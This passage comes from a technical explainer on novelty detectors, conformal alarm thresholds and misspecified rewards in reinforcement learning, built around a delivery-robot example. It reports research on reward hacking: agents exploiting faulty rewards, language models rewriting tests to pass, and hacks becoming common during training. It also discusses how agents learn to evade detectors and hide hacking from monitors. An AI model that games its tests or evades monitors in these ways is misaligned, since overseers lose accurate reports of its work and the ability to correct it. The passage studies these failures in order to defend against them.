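| STI | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Forward reconstruction error | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 28.5% | 131.8 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Occupancy-only | 0.862 | 35.0% | 59.9 |
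| State autoencoder | 0.861 | 32.9% | 30.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 |

ACTI's lead over PEDM was largest for the weakest faults, with an AUROC of 0.923 against 0.827. ACTI also scored a transition in about 1.7 microseconds, compared with 222 for PEDM. However, the idea behind ACTI seems to contribute nothing, since a version that only measures how likely the transition is forwards had about the same AUROC and raised its alarms about two steps earlier. Mittag and colleagues recommend that version over their own method. They credit the good results to using the action, correcting for the usual score at each step, and smoothing. As they describe it, PEDM had neither the correction nor the smoothing, so it might perform as well if it had both.

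An alarm that went off on a random 5% of steps, regardless of the data, would have an average delay of 19 steps. Ten of the fifteen detectors were slower than this baseline because their false alarms come in clusters rather than at random. ACTI's delay of 11.1 steps is better, but some of its early alarms must be due to luck. DEXTER+C is at a disadvantage in this comparison because its threshold limits the share of undisturbed episodes with an alarm, while the other detectors may raise alarms on 5% of all undisturbed steps.

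Even the best of these detectors falls far short of what the delivery robot would need. ACTI has a 12.8% false-alarm rate at 95% detection, so if one step in 10,000 is unfamiliar, about one alarm in 1,350 would be genuine. The firm would have to raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate was closer to 0.01%, and neither benchmark reports how many faults the detectors would still catch at that rate. AUROC doesn't show this either, because it averages over all thresholds, nearly all of which would be useless to the firm.

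### Injected faults and misplaced rewards

Both benchmarks count every step after a fault starts as unfamiliar, whether or not the fault makes the reward a worse guide to what the designer wants. A noisy altimeter doesn't, because the lander should still land gently on its pad. Neither benchmark includes the opposite case, in which the equipment works but the reward is wrong, such as when a person is standing on the landing pad. The lander's state doesn't include people, just as the delivery robot's features don't include the dog.

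In the follow-up's one test involving the reward, the researchers changed only the recorded rewards. The scores of all fifteen detectors stayed exactly the same, because none of them uses the reward. A CUSUM that did use it detected the change, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew. Such a detector would be useful if a software error corrupted the reward signal, but it would not detect the delivery robot's fast pass, because the robot had already received rewards of 1.0 in the depot yard.

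The policies in both benchmarks are also frozen, and the researchers decide when each fault begins. A robot that keeps learning in town would instead learn to seek out the reward's mistakes. To test a detector on this, researchers would need a simulation with two rewards, a designed one that the agent learns from and a true one that only the researchers use, as in Lavaland. They could then label the steps where the best action differs between the two rewards, and measure how many of those steps raise an alarm.

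## Conformal thresholds when the agent's own policy changes the data

In the follow-up benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, the percentile rule gave almost exactly the false-alarm rate they had chosen, because the fresh runs came from the same frozen policies as the calibration runs. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that guarantee a limit on how often such a rule raises an alarm on familiar cases. The guarantee holds for any detector and any distribution of scores, as long as new familiar cases are drawn in the same way as the calibration cases. A robot that keeps learning breaks this condition, because the states it encounters change as its driving changes.

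### A threshold from ranks

The firm fits a detector on part of the depot's logs, then computes novelty scores for a calibration set of other familiar cases that the detector has never processed. Scores from the fitting data would be misleading. An autoencoder, for example, reconstructs the states it trained on unusually well, so their scores would make the threshold too low.

The conformal p-value of a new case depends on how its score ranks among the n calibration scores:

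p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If the firm has 99 calibration scores and two of them are at least as high as the new one, p is 3/100. With a 5% target, the detector raises an alarm when p is 0.05 or less, which happens exactly when the new score exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score. In general, with n calibration scores and a target α, the threshold is the score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up (Binny and Dixit, 2025, *Who Moved My Distribution?*). If that rank is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the detector never raises an alarm, so a 5% target needs at least 19 scores.

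The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally likely. When the new score is sorted together with the 99 others, it is therefore equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It raises an alarm only if it is among the five highest, which has a 5% chance. Ties can only make alarms rarer. The proof makes no assumptions about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the detector.

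### What the 5% covers

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the firm might have collected, and the firm has only one. With 99 scores, the true false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and in about one set in ten it is above 7.9%. For assurance about its own set, the firm can use a higher rank. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) computes that rank from a binomial distribution. If the firm accepts a 10% chance that its true false-alarm rate exceeds 5%, the threshold for 99 scores moves from the 95th smallest score to the 98th.

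The 5% is also an average over all kinds of familiar state, so a detector can meet it while flagging 2% of steps in the yard and 32% of steps in the corridors.

The theorem does not guarantee any detection rate. A detector that draws its scores at random satisfies it while raising alarms on 5% of familiar cases and 5% of unfamiliar ones.

### One score per episode

Successive steps of a trip are not exchangeable. The robot's state at step 300 is almost the same as at step 299, and the yard always comes before the street. A thousand steps from one trip cover 100 seconds of driving and perhaps three or four different situations, so treating them as a thousand separate cases will badly overstate what the firm knows.

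The per-episode rule avoids this by using only the highest score from each episode. Binny and Dixit apply it to whole trajectories. If the trips themselves are exchangeable, the guarantee applies to the share of trips with any false alarm.

This rule needs many episodes and sets a much higher threshold. Suppose the firm has 99 trips of 500 steps, and the five highest trip scores come from five brief spikes. The threshold, which is the 95th smallest trip score, is then roughly the fifth-highest score of all 49,500 steps, and the detector misses every deviation that scores below it.

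Robots that work side by side raise the same problem, since five robots in one yard meet the same pedestrians. Cherenson and Panagou treat a whole mission as one case. In one of their examples, at least four of five robots must stay within their error limits, so the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five robots' scores. The calibration set then has one score per mission, regardless of the number of robots.

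### A guarantee on detection

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* claims to guarantee a true positive rate of 1 − δ for a chosen δ, which goes beyond limiting false alarms. Its detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders, which reconstruct the next state given the current one. To calibrate it, the researchers run the trained policy in its training environment, pool the reconstruction errors of all five networks and sort them. The threshold is the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm when all five errors on a new transition are at or above the threshold.

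With δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the pooled errors on familiar transitions. A familiar transition avoids an alarm only if at least one network rebuilds it with an error below this threshold. Only 5% of the pooled errors are that small, so between 75% and 95% of familiar transitions raise an alarm. The paper acknowledges this high false-positive rate, gives it as one reason for using several networks, and leaves further improvement to later work.

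The calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions, so the guarantee applies only to familiar ones. Under it, one network's error on a familiar transition exceeds the threshold with probability 1 − δ, and each such case is a false alarm. The 1 − δ guarantee extends to unfamiliar transitions only if their errors tend to be at least as large, but autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar states well. Even if the errors are that large, the guaranteed detection rate only equals the false-alarm rate, which a random detector also achieves. Requiring all five errors to exceed the threshold can lower the guaranteed probability to 1 − 5δ. The calibration transitions also come from one continuing run, so they are not exchangeable.

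The experiments report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so they don't test the guarantee. The detector's overall AUROC was between 0.759 and 0.875 in four simulations, higher than that of the four detectors it was compared with.

No method can guarantee a detection rate for unfamiliar states from familiar cases alone, because without assumptions about the unfamiliar states, they could have any scores, including low ones.

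### A better policy and three times the alarms

Suppose the firm calibrates its detector on individual steps, sampled far enough apart to count as exchangeable. The robot spends 90% of its time in the yard (region A), where the detector fires on 2% of steps, and 10% in the corridors (region B), where it fires on 32%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, which is the planned rate.

Then the robot learns that the corridors are a shortcut and divides its time equally between them and the yard. The rate becomes 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 32% = 17%. It changes because the new steps aren't exchangeable with the old ones, even though the detector, the yard and the corridors are the same as before and the robot has entered no new kind of state.

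Reweighting the old data corrects for the change in policy. Each calibration step gets a weight equal to the share of time the new policy spends in that step's region divided by the share the old policy spent there.

| Region | Old share | New share | Weight | Calibration steps | Alarms among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, yard | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 900 | 18 |
| B, corridors | 10% | 50% | 5 | 100 | 32 |

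The weighted number of alarms is 18 × 0.56 + 32 × 5 ≈ 170, out of a total weight of 1,000. The firm can predict the 17% alarm rate before the new policy is used, and raise the threshold until the weighted rate is back at 5%.

The corrected threshold is less certain than the original because 100 corridor steps now carry half of the total weight. The usual measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 360 here. The 1,000 weighted steps therefore give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones.

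Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) developed the theory of this method, weighted conformal prediction. It applies when the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same, as Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) recount in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. The method also gives the new case a weight and, because that case's score is not yet part of the calibration set, treats the score as infinite when computing the threshold.

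This weighting can prevent the detector from firing in places the new policy visits much more often than the old one did. Suppose the old policy spent 0.1% of its time on a certain street and the new one spends 10% there. Each step on that street gets a weight of 100, and about one of the 1,000 calibration steps comes from it. A new step there then holds 100 / 1,100, or 9%, of the total weight. That is more than the 5% target, so the threshold is infinite and the detector cannot fire. The false-alarm guarantee holds there only because the detector never raises an alarm. On a street the old policy never entered, computing the weight would require dividing by zero, and the method gives no guarantee. Novel states are most likely to occur in places the old policy rarely or never visited.

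The firm can work around this by treating an infinite threshold as a separate alarm, meaning that the reference set is too sparse to support a decision. Prinster and colleagues similarly suggest that an uninformative prediction could trigger deferral to an expert.

Robots have a further problem, because a policy specifies how likely each action is, but the share of time spent in each region also depends on the surroundings. If the surroundings behave the same under both policies, their effect cancels for whole trips, and a trip's weight is the product of the action probability ratios along it. This product can grow very large over many steps. If the new policy is 5% more likely to choose each action of a 500-step trip, the trip's weight is 1.05⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 billion. Reweighting therefore works much better for single decisions than for long episodes.

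### When the policy has learned from the calibration data

Ordinary weights require that the new distribution not depend on the calibration data. A learning robot often violates this too. If the calibration trips happened to include some unusually smooth runs through the corridors, the robot may have learned from them to prefer corridors. Fannjiang and colleagues (2022) named this feedback covariate shift and extended the weights to handle one round of it. Each additional round of learning adds further dependence.

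Prinster and colleagues proved in 2024 that conformal prediction can handle any joint distribution of the data that has a density, exchangeable or not. Suppose we know the values in the calibration set and the new value, but not the order in which they arrived. Some orders are more likely than others. The probability that a particular value came last is

(total probability of all orders that end with it) / (total probability of all orders)

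and this serves as the value's weight. If the data are exchangeable, all orders are equally likely, each of 100 values gets a weight of 1/100, and the result is the ordinary rule.

If the old policy made the first of two steps and the new policy made the second, and one step is from the yard and the other from the corridors, there are two possible orders. Yard then corridor has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and corridor then yard has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The new policy therefore made the corridor step with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The earlier weights of 5 for the corridor step and 0.56 for the yard step give the same answer, since 5 / (5 + 0.56) ≈ 0.9.

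The calculation is generally infeasible because it requires the joint distribution of the data and a sum over every order of the points. Twenty calibration points and one new one have 21! orders, about 5 × 10¹⁹. When the agent itself causes the shift, much of the joint distribution cancels because the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in every order. The remaining terms depend on the probabilities with which the agent chose its inputs, which the agent knows. With 100 initial points and five later steps, there are still about 12 billion terms, so Prinster and colleagues consider only the last few steps. Using the last two leaves about 11,000 terms.

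They tested this on protein design and on active learning, where a model chooses which data points to have labelled. Both are prediction tasks, so the guarantee is about how often an interval contains the true value. Over five rounds of protein design, the new method maintained the guaranteed rate, while ordinary and one-step conformal prediction fell below it in some rounds. In active learning, the new method maintained the rate over 70 steps. But in protein design with a neural network, some intervals were infinitely wide, like the infinite threshold on the rarely visited street. To address this, they describe limiting how far the agent's choices can move from the original data.

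### Adjusting the threshold afterwards, and betting against it

Adaptive conformal inference, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), needs no weights. It corrects the threshold after the fact. A simple variant, with a small step size η, is

- after an alarm, raise the threshold by 0.95η;
- after a step without an alarm, lower it by 0.05η.

So one alarm raises the threshold as much as nineteen steps without an alarm lower it. After T steps the threshold has moved by η × (number of alarms − 0.05T). If the threshold stays within a range of width R, the alarm rate is within R/(ηT) of 5%, whatever the robot does. With η = 0.01 and R = 2, the alarm rate is within 2 percentage points of 5% after 10,000 steps.

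The guarantee applies only to the long-run average. A detector with a 5% target alarm rate meets it exactly if it raises no alarms for 19 hours and then alarms continuously for one. In the active learning tests by Prinster and colleagues, the coverage of adaptive conformal inference also fell below the target at some stages.

The rule has a worse problem in novelty detection because it counts every alarm as a mistake. If the delivery robot moves into town for good and every street is unfamiliar, the threshold rises until only 5% of steps raise an alarm. An operator who reviews alarms can prevent this by marking the genuine ones, so that only false alarms raise the threshold, but the method then depends on a person's judgement at every alarm.

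Conformal martingales monitor whether the calibration still holds instead of repairing it. If the data are exchangeable and each new score is ranked against all earlier ones, with ties broken at random, the resulting p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor bets against this, starting with a capital of 1 and multiplying it at each step by a factor that averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread. By Ville's inequality, if the data are exchangeable, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

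In the two-region example, a suitable factor is 3.4 when p is at most 0.05 and 0.874 otherwise, which averages 0.05 × 3.4 + 0.95 × 0.874 = 1 on the old data. Under the new policy, p falls below 0.05 on 17% of steps, and the capital typically grows by about 10% a step, so it reaches 20 after about 31 independent steps. The monitor reliably detects a change, but it can't distinguish a new street from a shortcut the robot has learned unless the firm first corrects the p-values for the change of policy.

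### Limiting the policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, restrict the policy instead of adjusting the threshold. Their method starts from a safe policy π₀, whose rate of some harmful or unwanted outcome is known to be acceptable, and an optimised policy π₁ that nobody has tried. It combines them into

π(a | x) ∝ min( π₁(a | x), β × π₀(a | x) )

where x is the situation and a is the action. The new policy may follow the optimised one, but the ratio of the optimised policy to the safe one counts only up to the bound β. A very small β gives back the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

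Suppose the delivery robot chooses between two routes for each order, and these routes are the two regions. For simplicity, both routes take equally long. The safe policy takes the corridors 10% of the time, and the optimised policy takes them 50% of the time. The firm accepts an alarm on at most 10% of steps.

| β | Share of time in corridors | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 10% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 17% | 7.0% |
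| 1.8 | 26% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 50% | 17.0% |

β can be at most about 1.8. The robot draws a route from the optimised policy. It always accepts the yard and accepts the corridors 36% of the time, drawing again after a rejection. The detector keeps its old threshold and sensitivity. An action that the safe policy never takes still has zero probability, so the robot doesn't go where the weights would be invalid.

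The method chooses β using the safe policy's data. It tries values in ascending order and estimates the risk of each resulting policy by reweighting the past losses. As a precaution, it adds the worst possible loss for the new case, with the largest weight that case could have. It stops at the first β whose estimated risk exceeds the limit and keeps the one before. It searches upwards because the estimated risk can rise and then fall again, so picking the largest β with an acceptable estimate might select one whose estimate was low by luck.

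The theorem states that the average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where α is the limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration point were replaced by another. With α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the bound is 11.8%. The proof assumes that the safe policy really meets the limit, that losses are bounded, that the policies give positive probability to the same actions, that some β passes the check, and that the weights are exact. The method's actual weights are approximations, which treat all past policies as one mixture. The situations x must also keep coming from a stable distribution. That is reasonable for orders arriving at a depot, but less so for speeds ten times a second, where each action helps to decide the next situation.

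The limits worked in experiments on tasks of this simpler kind. On three regression data sets, a learner chose its own training data, with at most 20% of its choices allowed to be unsuitable. It stayed within this limit while its predictions improved, and on some data sets it ended up more accurate than an unrestricted learner. In a second task, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols meant to resemble biological molecules. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Limits above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

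For a robot, the result depends on which loss the firm chooses. If the loss counts alarms, the method limits how often the robot enters states that look unfamiliar. To limit actual harm instead, the firm needs records of harm from the safe policy's trips. Errors in the designed reward don't affect those records as long as people made them independently of the reward.

### Assurance for a single deployment

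A 10% limit on the average alarm rate still allows individual policies to exceed 10%. If half of all calibration sets lead to a policy with 2% alarms and the other half to one with 18%, the average is 10%, but a firm with a calibration set from the second half gets 18%. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim for a limit that fails with at most a chosen probability δ in every round.

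Guo and colleagues also replace the approximate weights. They build a table with one row per policy and one column per data point, where each entry is the probability that the policy gave to the action at that point. They rescale the rows and columns in turn until every row and column sums to 1, a procedure called the Sinkhorn algorithm, and take the weights from the last row. In the two-step example with the yard and the corridors, this method gives the corridor step a weight of 0.75 instead of the exact 0.9, so it would underestimate the risk there. That example is an extreme case because it has only two data points, and Guo and colleagues report that the error was small in their own tests.

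The method then estimates the risk of every candidate policy and adds a safety margin. The margin covers the largest underestimate among all the candidates, so it holds whichever one the firm picks. The method sets the size of the margin by simulation, multiplying each data point's contribution by random numbers. If no candidate stays below the limit, the agent falls back on the safe policy.

This guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, not for any particular amount of data. It also assumes a fixed, finite list of candidates, a positive probability for every action, and data-collecting policies that stabilize over time.

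| Test | Risk | Limit | Allowed failures (δ) | Policy learns from its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | missed cancers | 4% | 10% | yes |
| Stock investment | picking the worst investment | 10% | 10% | yes |
| SafetyBench, a question set | wrong answers among those given | 10% | 20% | no |
| Medical claims | false claims among those kept | varied | 20% | no |

On the first three tests, it had the lowest risk of any method compared. On the medical claims, Learn-then-Test, an older method with a similar guarantee, was much more cautious and so kept fewer true claims. Only the first two tests contain the feedback that motivates the work, and actions in those tests do not change the situations that follow. Guo and colleagues list safe exploration in reinforcement learning as future work.

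### Surroundings that react

All these weights rely on the world behaving the same under the old and new policies, but pedestrians react to what the robot does. If the delivery robot starts to leave more room, people may walk closer to it, and the calibration data will no longer match their behavior.

Binny and Dixit study this problem in simulated vehicles that predict each other's movements. Conformal calibration gives a vehicle a safety margin around each prediction, but once it drives with that margin, the others respond and the prediction errors change. Their method repeatedly calibrates the margin, drives with it and collects new data, moving only part of the way to the newly calibrated margin each time. They prove that the margin converges if the other vehicles' reaction is weak enough. For example, if changing the margin by 10 centimetres changes the next calibrated margin by 5 centimetres,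 the remaining gap shrinks every round, but if it changes the next one by 12 centimetres, the proof no longer applies.

In the two-vehicle tests, one vehicle used margins, and the target for errors outside the margin was 15%. In the three-vehicle tests, all three used margins, and the target was 10%.

| | Two: outside margin | Two: collisions | Two: success | Three: outside margin | Three: collisions | Three: success |
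|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeatedly, with retrained predictor | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once was far too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too optimistic with three. So the firm can't assume that the error will be on the safe side. The table counts single predictions, but the guarantee covers the worst prediction in a whole trajectory, so the target is harder to meet than it looks from these figures. When Binny and Dixit ran repeated calibration without retraining for longer, the margins with three vehicles began to change again.

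Cherenson and Panagou want the guarantee to hold after every update, without waiting for the process to settle. They assume that changing the margin changes the scores by at most κ times as much, where κ is known. The new margin must then be at least the calibrated threshold plus κ times the change in margin. Suppose the current margin is 0.50 metres, the calibrated threshold is 0.30 and κ is 0.5. The margin can drop only to about 0.37 in the first round, since 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.13 is about 0.37. If the threshold stays at 0.30, the margin can drop to about 0.32 in the next round. When no margin satisfies the condition, the robots return to an initial margin that the firm must already know to be safe.

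Engineers can derive κ for a team of robots from the robots' control programs and physics. For pedestrians, the firm could only estimate κ from trials in which it deliberately changes the margin, and people may react differently once they get used to the robots.

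## Unfamiliar states and wrong rewards: what an alarm tells the agent

A conformal threshold limits how often a detector raises an alarm in familiar states. It does not indicate whether the reward is wrong in the states that trigger an alarm. The reward can be right or wrong in both familiar and unfamiliar states.

### Four cases

| | The reward is right | The reward is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | Passing somebody at a metre in a depot corridor | Circling the depot yard while the parcels wait |
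| Unfamiliar state | Driving along a street with nobody within 100 metres | Passing a pedestrian at full speed |

An alarm is useful beside the pedestrian but a nuisance in the empty street. The delivery robot's designed reward has a term for speed but none for parcels. This did no harm while the firm assigned every trip, but if the robot can choose its own route, it can circle the yard at 2 m/s and collect a reward of 2.0 per step until its battery runs out. The reward is wrong here, but there is no alarm because every state along the way is in the depot's logs.

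Suppose staff review 1,000 of the agent's steps in town. The detector raised an alarm on 200 of them, and the reward was wrong on 20 of those 200 and on 5 of the other 800. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a wrong reward from 2.5% to 10%. That justifies a closer look, but the reward is still right for nine out of ten alarms.

An agent can also act badly in an unfamiliar state when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that learned to visit marked locations in the correct order by following a partner who knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that took the worst possible order, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included its past rewards, which were correct. An alarm about the new partner would have been useful, but a better reward would not have helped.

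### The argument for an alarm

The case for novelty detection as a protection against a wrong reward has three premises:

1. Wrong rewards occur mostly in unfamiliar states.
2. The detector raises an alarm in those states.
3. The agent has something safer to do after an alarm.

If 80% of wrong rewards occur in unfamiliar states, the detector catches 90% of those, and the response prevents harm in 70% of the cases caught, the detector and response together prevent about half the harm, because the three rates multiply.

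### Wrong rewards in familiar states

The way designers work supports the first premise. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a designer usually imagines a range of behaviour and writes a reward that captures the objective within it. In their traffic simulation, a program controls a few of the cars near a motorway. The designed reward is average speed, and the true reward is short commutes. When the cars drive as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a policy that maximises average speed stops its cars on the slip road, which human drivers almost never do. Traffic on the motorway then never has to slow down for them, but everybody behind them is stuck. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the link between the designed and true rewards broke down in a similar way in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a language model,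 and in a small grid world.

The traffic failure comes from an earlier study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They tested nine faulty rewards, comparing each with a true reward, across four environments: the traffic simulation, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some of the faulty rewards gave a goal the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured speed only near the junction. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times as large.

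In five of the nine cases, optimising the faulty reward led to a low true reward. In four of these five, the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the traffic simulation, small networks let their car merge, while larger ones stopped it. In Riverraid, where the faulty reward was for surviving without shooting, some agents found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of a level while the game continues.

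The agents found these strategies in the environments where they trained. If a detector's reference set consists of training states, it will include many cars standing on slip roads, so the detector will not flag them. They would stand out against a reference set of human driving. The choice of reference set even affects whether the designed reward looks reasonable. Laidlaw and colleagues found that speed and short commutes were positively correlated under human-like driving, while Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for much the same pair of rewards in their agents' own runs.

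The reference set should therefore consist of behaviour that somebody has found acceptable, which is harder to collect than it seems. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in two program files, one for the answer and one that tests it. A model could edit both, so it could pass by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test. Two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning learned to cheat. The researchers then had the others first imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which were cheats. The cheats were included because the researchers followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test. After reinforcement learning, one model cheated in 96.3% of its answers.

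A detector fitted to those solutions would have nearly 190 cheats in its reference set. If it uses a nearest-neighbour score, one of them is enough to make a similar cheat look familiar.

A rare hack can also become common during training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which language models learned programming exercises with a loophole. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit the loophole. Models that cheated more at the start did not always reach this point sooner. A simulator fitted to a few smaller runs predicted the median onset with an error of 11.3%, so developers can use it to choose an order of exercises that delays hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that language models often needed several games to discover a hack, and were much more likely to hack again after the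 first hack. If a detector keeps adding recent behaviour to its reference set, it will soon treat such a hack as normal, so the firm should freeze the set before training starts.

### Polynomaly

Pan and colleagues also proposed a test called Polynomaly, in which a detector classifies whole policies instead of single states. Given a trusted policy that people have checked and found acceptable, the detector must decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. The test has 74 policies in five tasks, 38 of them problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

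Their detectors run the unknown policy and compare its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would give in the same states. For each comparison, they calculate the distance between the two distributions using two standard measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. The score is the average or the range of these distances over the run. The table gives the AUROC.

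| Task | Problematic policies | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weight | 7 of 10 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 9 of 16 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed instead of commute | 7 of 23 | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 9 of 12 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
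| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one task. These figures are also coarse. The first task has only 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, so a single pair can change the AUROC by almost 0.05. Pan and colleagues also report the best F1 score over all thresholds. On the first task it is 0.824 for all three detectors, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

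These were simple first attempts from 2022, and later work improved on the idea behind them. Laidlaw and colleagues showed why comparing actions can mislead. In the insulin simulation, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each decision, so its actions look nearly the same, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states that the two policies visit reveals the difference. For classical reinforcement learning, Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reports detectors that caught 81.7% of reward hacking across 15 environments, with 78.4% of alarms genuine. The share of genuine alarms would be lower where hacking is rarer.

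### Selection against a detector

A detection rate is usually measured on unfamiliar cases that a researcher collected, but an optimiser selects its own. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options, of which 100 are badly overrated. The detector catches each overrated option with 99% probability and passes all the others. If the agent picked at random from the options that pass, it would choose an overrated one about once in 900 decisions.

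The agent picks the option with the highest score, and the overrated ones score highest, so it picks an overrated option whenever the detector misses any. If the detector misses 1% of overrated options and there are 100 of them, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 10 overrated options it is 10%, and with 1,000 it is nearly 100%. To keep it at 5% with 100 overrated options, the detector could miss only about one in 2,000. The same detector therefore gives less protection as the agent gets better at finding options.

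This calculation assumes that the detector's misses are independent. If the overrated options are all alike, the detector tends to catch all of them or none, and the probability can be as low as 1%. However, once a learning agent has found an overrated option that the detector misses, it will choose that option again because it scored well. And if an option differs from familiar ones only in something the detector doesn't measure, such as the sleeping dog, the detector will miss it every time.

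The pressure to evade an alarm is greatest when training penalises the alarm itself, because the agent then learns to keep its novelty score low. Pan and colleagues warn that a policy will optimise against any detector in its training objective, so the detector must withstand deliberate evasion. Deng and colleagues warn that a monitor built into the reward can teach a language model to hide its reward hacking. Keeping the alarm out of the reward reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, because a robot that earns nothing while an alarm holds it still will learn to avoid alarms.

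### Stopping, falling back and lowering the reward

Stopping is the simplest response to an alarm, but it is unsafe on a level crossing, and the street is just as unfamiliar when the robot starts again.

Falling back on a trusted policy keeps the robot moving, but a policy that worked at the depot has no practice on steep streets and may not be trustworthy there. A simpler rule, such as crawling to the kerb, may be a better fallback. Relying on a trusted policy also gives up any improvement from further learning. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, found that in three simulated robot tasks, copies of agents frozen after some initial training did much worse than agents that kept learning.

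Lowering the reward of unfamiliar states discourages the agent from going there at all. Risk-averse planning, discounts for disagreement between models and penalties on a reward model's novelty score all work this way. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the difference between the states and actions that the new policy visits and those the trusted policy visits. They measure it with the χ² divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's visits, of

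(new share of visits) / (trusted share of visits) − 1

When the delivery robot goes from spending 10% of its time in the corridors to 50%, the two ratios are 5 and 0.56, and the divergence is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.56 − 1 ≈ 1.78. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (designed gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the trusted policy, and each gain is in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. With r = 0.8, the square root is 0.8. The new policy is sure to beat the trusted one only if the designed reward rises by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The theorem does not cover a policy that goes where the trusted one never goes.

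The table gives the median true reward in four environments, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed reward alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| None, trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Penalty on different actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on different states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
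| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The trusted policy alone avoids most of the damage, and the penalty on states and actions improves on it in every environment. But these figures are for the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, and a designer who can't measure that reward can't choose the strength this way.

Sometimes no strength of the distance penalty makes the wanted policy score highest. Suppose the trusted policy earns 10 in designed reward, the policy the designer wants earns 14, and a hack earns 30. The wanted policy is at distance 2 from the trusted one, and the hack is at distance 4. The wanted policy beats the trusted one only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 2, and beats the hack only if it is above 8. Opryshko and colleagues checked whether a suitable strength existed in four grid worlds, with ten training runs in each. With one way of deriving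 policies from the trained networks, it existed in every run of one grid world and in no run of the other three. With another way, it existed in 0% to 60% of runs.

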